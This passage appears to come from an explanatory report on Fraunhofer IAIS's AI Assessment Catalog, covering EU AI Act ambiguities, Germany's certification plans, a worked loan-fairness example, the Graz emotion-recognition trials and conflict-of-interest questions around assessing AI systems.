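When the Act came into force, Poretschkin welcomed it and compared the situation to the introduction of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, when companies also lacked experience in applying the rules to particular cases. A year later, in an article for the German actuaries' association (Poretschkin 2025, *Die Europäische KI-Verordnung*), he was more critical. He judged the uncertainty to be clearly greater than with the GDPR, partly because the Act leaves many terms open to interpretation.

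One of them is "artificial intelligence" itself. His example is logistic regression, a statistical method that an insurer might use to estimate the probability that a customer will become unable to work:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x values are facts about the customer, such as age, and the b values are weights estimated from past cases. Because the weights come from data, the method can count as machine learning. But people chose the form of the equation and often the facts that go into it, so it could also count as a set of rules for simple data processing, which would put it outside the Act. The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but Poretschkin thought their wording left the question open.

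He found similar problems in the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI that sets prices or assesses risks for individuals in life and health insurance. Their training data must be "sufficiently representative", but the Act does not define the phrase, so an insurer may not know whether its data should represent its present customers, its future ones or the whole population. Providers must also check the data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, but it is unclear which measure of fairness they should use.

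European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to fill these gaps. A company that follows them can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. Poretschkin complained that many of the standards were not yet available, although companies had already begun to implement the law. He advised companies to use existing international standards and guidance from regulators in the meantime. Where these fell short, he wanted lawyers, computer scientists and statisticians to work through concrete cases together. He thought a common language was essential, because technical people judge systems by numbers while lawyers tend to prefer verbal descriptions.

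This advice is sensible, and it also describes what his department sells. However carefully the department's experts work through a case, they cannot give a company the legal certainty of a harmonised standard. Poretschkin did not ask for the Act to be weakened or postponed, but two months later the Commission proposed delaying it, for much the same reason.

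## Who set the certification agenda, and what came of it?

On 22 May 2019, Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, announced at a congress in Bonn that they would develop a test catalogue for certifying AI. Technical testing organisations would use it to judge AI applications, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019). In Germany these organisations include the TÜV companies, which also inspect cars and lifts.

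The BSI brought long experience with IT security standards, which Dirk Hecker said were recognised and applied throughout Germany. The plan also suited the government of North Rhine-Westphalia. It had set up the KI.NRW platform in late 2018, and the platform's task included a seal of quality for trustworthy AI from the start. Andreas Pinkwart, then the state's economics minister, wanted certification to protect the label "AI made in Germany". His government sponsored the work, so the agenda was partly political.

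The white paper followed in July 2019. Nine of its 13 authors worked at IAIS. Jan Voosholz from the University of Bonn led the project with Poretschkin and Frauke Rostalski, and the philosopher Markus Gabriel's team in Bonn also took part.

An expert group set up by the European Commission had published recommendations on trustworthy AI that April. In the white paper's English edition, *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Cremers, Englander and colleagues called these recommendations too general for certification and noted that they left out national law. The team turned the recommendations into six areas that specialists could examine largely separately, and applied the legal principle of proportionality to conflicts between the areas. For example, an AI application that affects other people's rights should normally be transparent, but an opaque one may be acceptable in exceptional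 cases if the conflicting interests justify it.

Cremers and colleagues planned to publish the catalog in early 2020 and then begin certifying. They said the examiners would be neutral and accredited, meaning that a recognised body had confirmed their competence, but did not name that body.

### From white paper to Catalog

The AI Assessment Catalog came out in German in July 2021, about a year and a half late. During the delay, DIN and its electrical engineering counterpart published a standardization roadmap for AI, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The English version of the catalog came out in January 2023.

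The roadmap showed that suitable standards were still scarce. It also gave an example of a measurable criterion, the BLEU score, which compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The roadmap recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters, where a mistake can do more harm. Poretschkin and colleagues took up this example in the Catalog.

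The ZERTIFIZIERTE KI project began in March 2021 to develop the criteria further and build test tools. IAIS staff later also worked on MISSION KI's quality standard. The standard is voluntary and, unlike a harmonised European standard, gives a company no legal presumption of compliance.

### How the Catalog works

An assessment starts by describing the application and its limits. The application includes the model and the software around it. In a self-driving car, for instance, the modules that check the output of an AI pedestrian detector belong to the application, but the route planner does not.

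The examiner then considers six dimensions, each divided into risk areas:

| Dimension | Main concern | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Unjustified disadvantages for people or groups | 2 |
| Autonomy and control | How people and the system share tasks, and whether users can intervene | 2 |
| Transparency | Whether users and experts can understand and reproduce results | 4 |
| Reliability | Accuracy, robustness and estimates of uncertainty | 5 |
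| Safety and security | Accidents, attacks and manipulation | 3 |
| Data protection | Personal data and trade secrets | 3 |

For each dimension, the examiner rates the need for protection as low, medium or high, depending on the damage a malfunction could cause. This procedure comes from the BSI's method for ordinary IT security. The examiner can skip any dimension rated low. Reliability never gets a low rating, because if errors did no damage, random output would be just as useful.

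In the remaining dimensions, the examiner follows the steps in Wrobel's keynote, going from risks to criteria to the developers' evidence. The examiner can also run independent tests, which makes the result more trustworthy.

Finally, the examiner weighs the dimensions against each other. Publishing details of a model makes it more transparent, for example, but can also help attackers. A gap in one dimension may be acceptable if it is small enough and the developers can plausibly show that such a conflict makes it unavoidable.

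The Catalog sets no general minimum scores, because a score that suits one application would be too strict or too lax for another. This makes it widely applicable, but the outcome of an assessment depends heavily on who chooses the criteria.

### A credit-scoring model and fairness

For fairness, the Catalog lists automated lending as an example of a high need for protection, because the system controls access to an essential service. It rates the need as medium for software that suggests whom to tag in a social media photo, and low for a system that predicts machine failures.

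The bank first lists the groups the model might disadvantage, starting with those protected by German equal-treatment law, such as groups defined by sex, age or ethnic origin. It then decides which differences in treatment are justified. For example, it may be reasonable to reject applicants for having high debts, but not for being women.

Next, the bank needs a measure of fairness and a target range. The Catalog lists 19 possible definitions. Suppose the bank tests its model on past loans to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and accepts a gap of up to three percentage points:

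| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid their loan | 800 | 700 |
| Approved by the model | 720 (72%) | 720 (72%) |
| Repaid, but rejected by the model | 120 of 800 (15%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

The model passes if fairness means equal approval rates, but fails if it means that reliable borrowers should have the same chance of a loan, since that gap is five points. The bank has to justify its choice of definition and explain how it deals with the conflict. The second definition is easier to defend here, because the women in this example repay more often, and the model turns away a larger share of reliable women than of reliable men despite equal approval rates.

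The bank can then give some past cases more weight in training, or change the loss function so that training penalises unfair results. It has to test the model on new data and check that its other software does not add unfairness, for instance with a rule that sends certain applicants to a slower manual review. After launch, it monitors the results. The second risk area in this dimension covers later changes, such as new laws or a model that keeps learning.

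Closing the gap might mean approving more women who would not repay, which would make the model less accurate. The examiner would weigh this loss of reliability against the gain in fairness. Separate cut-off scores for women and men might also be illegal, and the bank has to check that its approach to fairness is legal.

A model that meets all the criteria could still be unfair. The bank knows about repayment only for people it lent money to, so this test reveals little about applicants it used to turn away.

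### Two trials with an art installation

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), researchers in Graz, Austria, tried out the Catalog on RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. A webcam photographs the viewer, and a small neural network from the open-source program EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. For their paper, *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, the researchers used the available code, articles and talks as the system's documentation. They filled the gaps with assumptions, for example about which of EmoPy's networks the installation used.

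They rated transparency and security low and the other four dimensions medium. To limit the work, they examined only reliability and fairness. They concluded that the system could pass on reliability with better documentation and more tests of its robustness. It was far from passing on fairness, because its developers had not defined the groups at risk or any measure of fairness.

The choice of system explains some of these difficulties. EmoPy's developers had stopped working on it years earlier, so nobody could fix the faults, although the lead developer answered questions. The researchers' comments on the Catalog itself apply more widely. They found it thorough and liked how it separates the model from the surrounding software. But using it took a lot of time, some questions were nearly identical, and there was little guidance on how to answer them. *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*,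 a poster about the trial by Autischer, Kowald and Waxnegger, adds that the process can be rigid.

Autischer and colleagues also criticised the Catalog's focus on documents, since none of its questions deals directly with a system's code. This makes the Catalog hard to use for a project that consists only of code, but it also lets a company undergo an assessment without revealing all its secrets.

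The Catalog's scale also differs from the AI Act's risk classes, as the medium ratings show. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, while the researchers considered how much harm it could do in an art installation. A company therefore cannot use the Catalog's ratings to determine its legal duties.

In a second trial in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the network so they could improve it. They used a larger network and more varied images, and labelled the faces by sex, age and race to check for fairness.

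| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the possible answers:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

With four emotions, the maximum is about 1.39, reached when each has a probability of 25 percent. The original network's value was close to this, so it assigned its chosen answers only slightly higher probabilities than the alternatives, which was not apparent from its documented accuracy.

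The researchers decided that the improved version met the Catalog's criteria for reliability and fairness, but an outside examiner might have been stricter. The network was right 68 percent of the time but assigned its answers a probability of 79 percent, so it was overconfident if both figures come from the same images. The Catalog lists unrealistic estimates of uncertainty as a risk area. The network was also right for only 46 percent of people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68 percent of younger people. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more training images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience.

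Autischer and colleagues were open about these decisions and about assessing their own system. But the trial shows how much freedom the Catalog leaves to whoever sets the limits. They recommended the Catalog as a guide for developers and as preparation for the AI Act, and stressed that using it does not amount to the conformity assessment the Act requires.

### The end of ZERTIFIZIERTE KI

Fraunhofer IAIS, the BSI, DIN and the universities of Bonn, Cologne and Aachen presented the results of their joint project in Bonn on 7 December 2026. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026) lists a uniform way of specifying what an examiner should test, a test platform, and prototype tools for testing models and data, which the partners tried out with companies from several industries. The partners also studied the economic potential of certification.

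The project ended with the publication of a new edition of the Catalog and a white paper on conformity assessment from a company's point of view. The new edition draws on the practical trials and relates the criteria to the AI Act in detail.

Malms, who led the project, said it had shown that companies can demonstrate the trustworthiness of real systems, not just on paper. Outsiders would need detailed results from the company trials to check this.

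Poretschkin said that AI systems now plan and act on their own, which poses new problems for assessors. The 2021 Catalog was not designed for such systems. It assumes that an application has a single AI component. An examiner can assess several components separately, but the Catalog does not cover how they interact. At the bank, one model might read an applicant's documents, a second might calculate the score and a third might write the refusal. Each could pass its own assessment, yet an error by the first could lead the other two to reject a reliable borrower and give a convincing but false reason. Poretschkin called the project's results an excellent starting point for assuring such systems, which suggests that much of that work remains.

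### No certificates so far

Nobody appears to have issued a certificate under the scheme planned in 2019. Malms described the project's results as a foundation for future laboratories that would develop, test and certify AI systems. The closest thing to a certificate was the seal from Munich Re's CertAI, which was a private service and not the accredited scheme.

One likely reason is the AI Act. After the European Commission proposed it in 2021, companies had to expect that European standards would eventually define the requirements. A certificate based on a German catalog might then have lost much of its value or needed expensive revision.

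Other organisations have gone ahead with certification. In November 2026, Germany's TÜV organisations presented their first joint AI certification programme after a pilot phase, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. TÜV Austria's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) promotes the certification service TRUSTIFAI, which is already available. It is unclear whether either uses IAIS's criteria. When the Graz researchers looked for a test catalogue to use, TÜV Austria had not published its full catalogue, whereas IAIS's was complete and free.

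### Is the Catalog a gold standard?

Fraunhofer IAIS has described the Catalog as a kind of "gold standard". People have downloaded it more than 7,000 times since 2021. This shows interest in a technical guideline of some 160 pages, but not how many people applied it or changed a system as a result. The Graz trials are better evidence, because outsiders chose the Catalog over two alternatives, worked through part of it and found faults in a real system.

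The Catalog is better described as a thorough public guideline than as a gold standard, which should give similar results when different people use it. The Catalog leaves the choice of measures and limits to its users, so two competent examiners could reach opposite conclusions about the same credit-scoring model. No European or international standard appears to have adopted it as a whole, although DIN's role in the project gave its ideas a route into standardization.

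### Writing the criteria and assessing the systems

IAIS writes criteria for trustworthy AI, advises companies on how to meet them and assesses AI systems. An assessor who has advised on a system is partly judging the institute's own work. The institute could also lose its next contract if the assessment is harsh. Since the Catalog has no fixed limits, an assessor could be lenient without breaking any rule. Even if its assessors are strict, IAIS benefits when its criteria become common, because more companies will need help with them. There is no public evidence that IAIS has passed a system it should have failed.

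This concern has good replies. Under the 2019 plan, IAIS would help write the criteria and accredited outsiders would examine the systems. The BSI, DIN and three universities also worked on the criteria, and anyone can read and criticise the Catalog. People who have assessed real systems are also likely to write more practical criteria.

The last point justifies combining research with some assessment work, but not advising on a system and then judging it. Outside examiners were meant to be the main safeguard against that, but the scheme to provide them has not started. Until it does, a company can hire one organisation for advice and another for assessment, and both can work from the same criteria because the Catalog is public.
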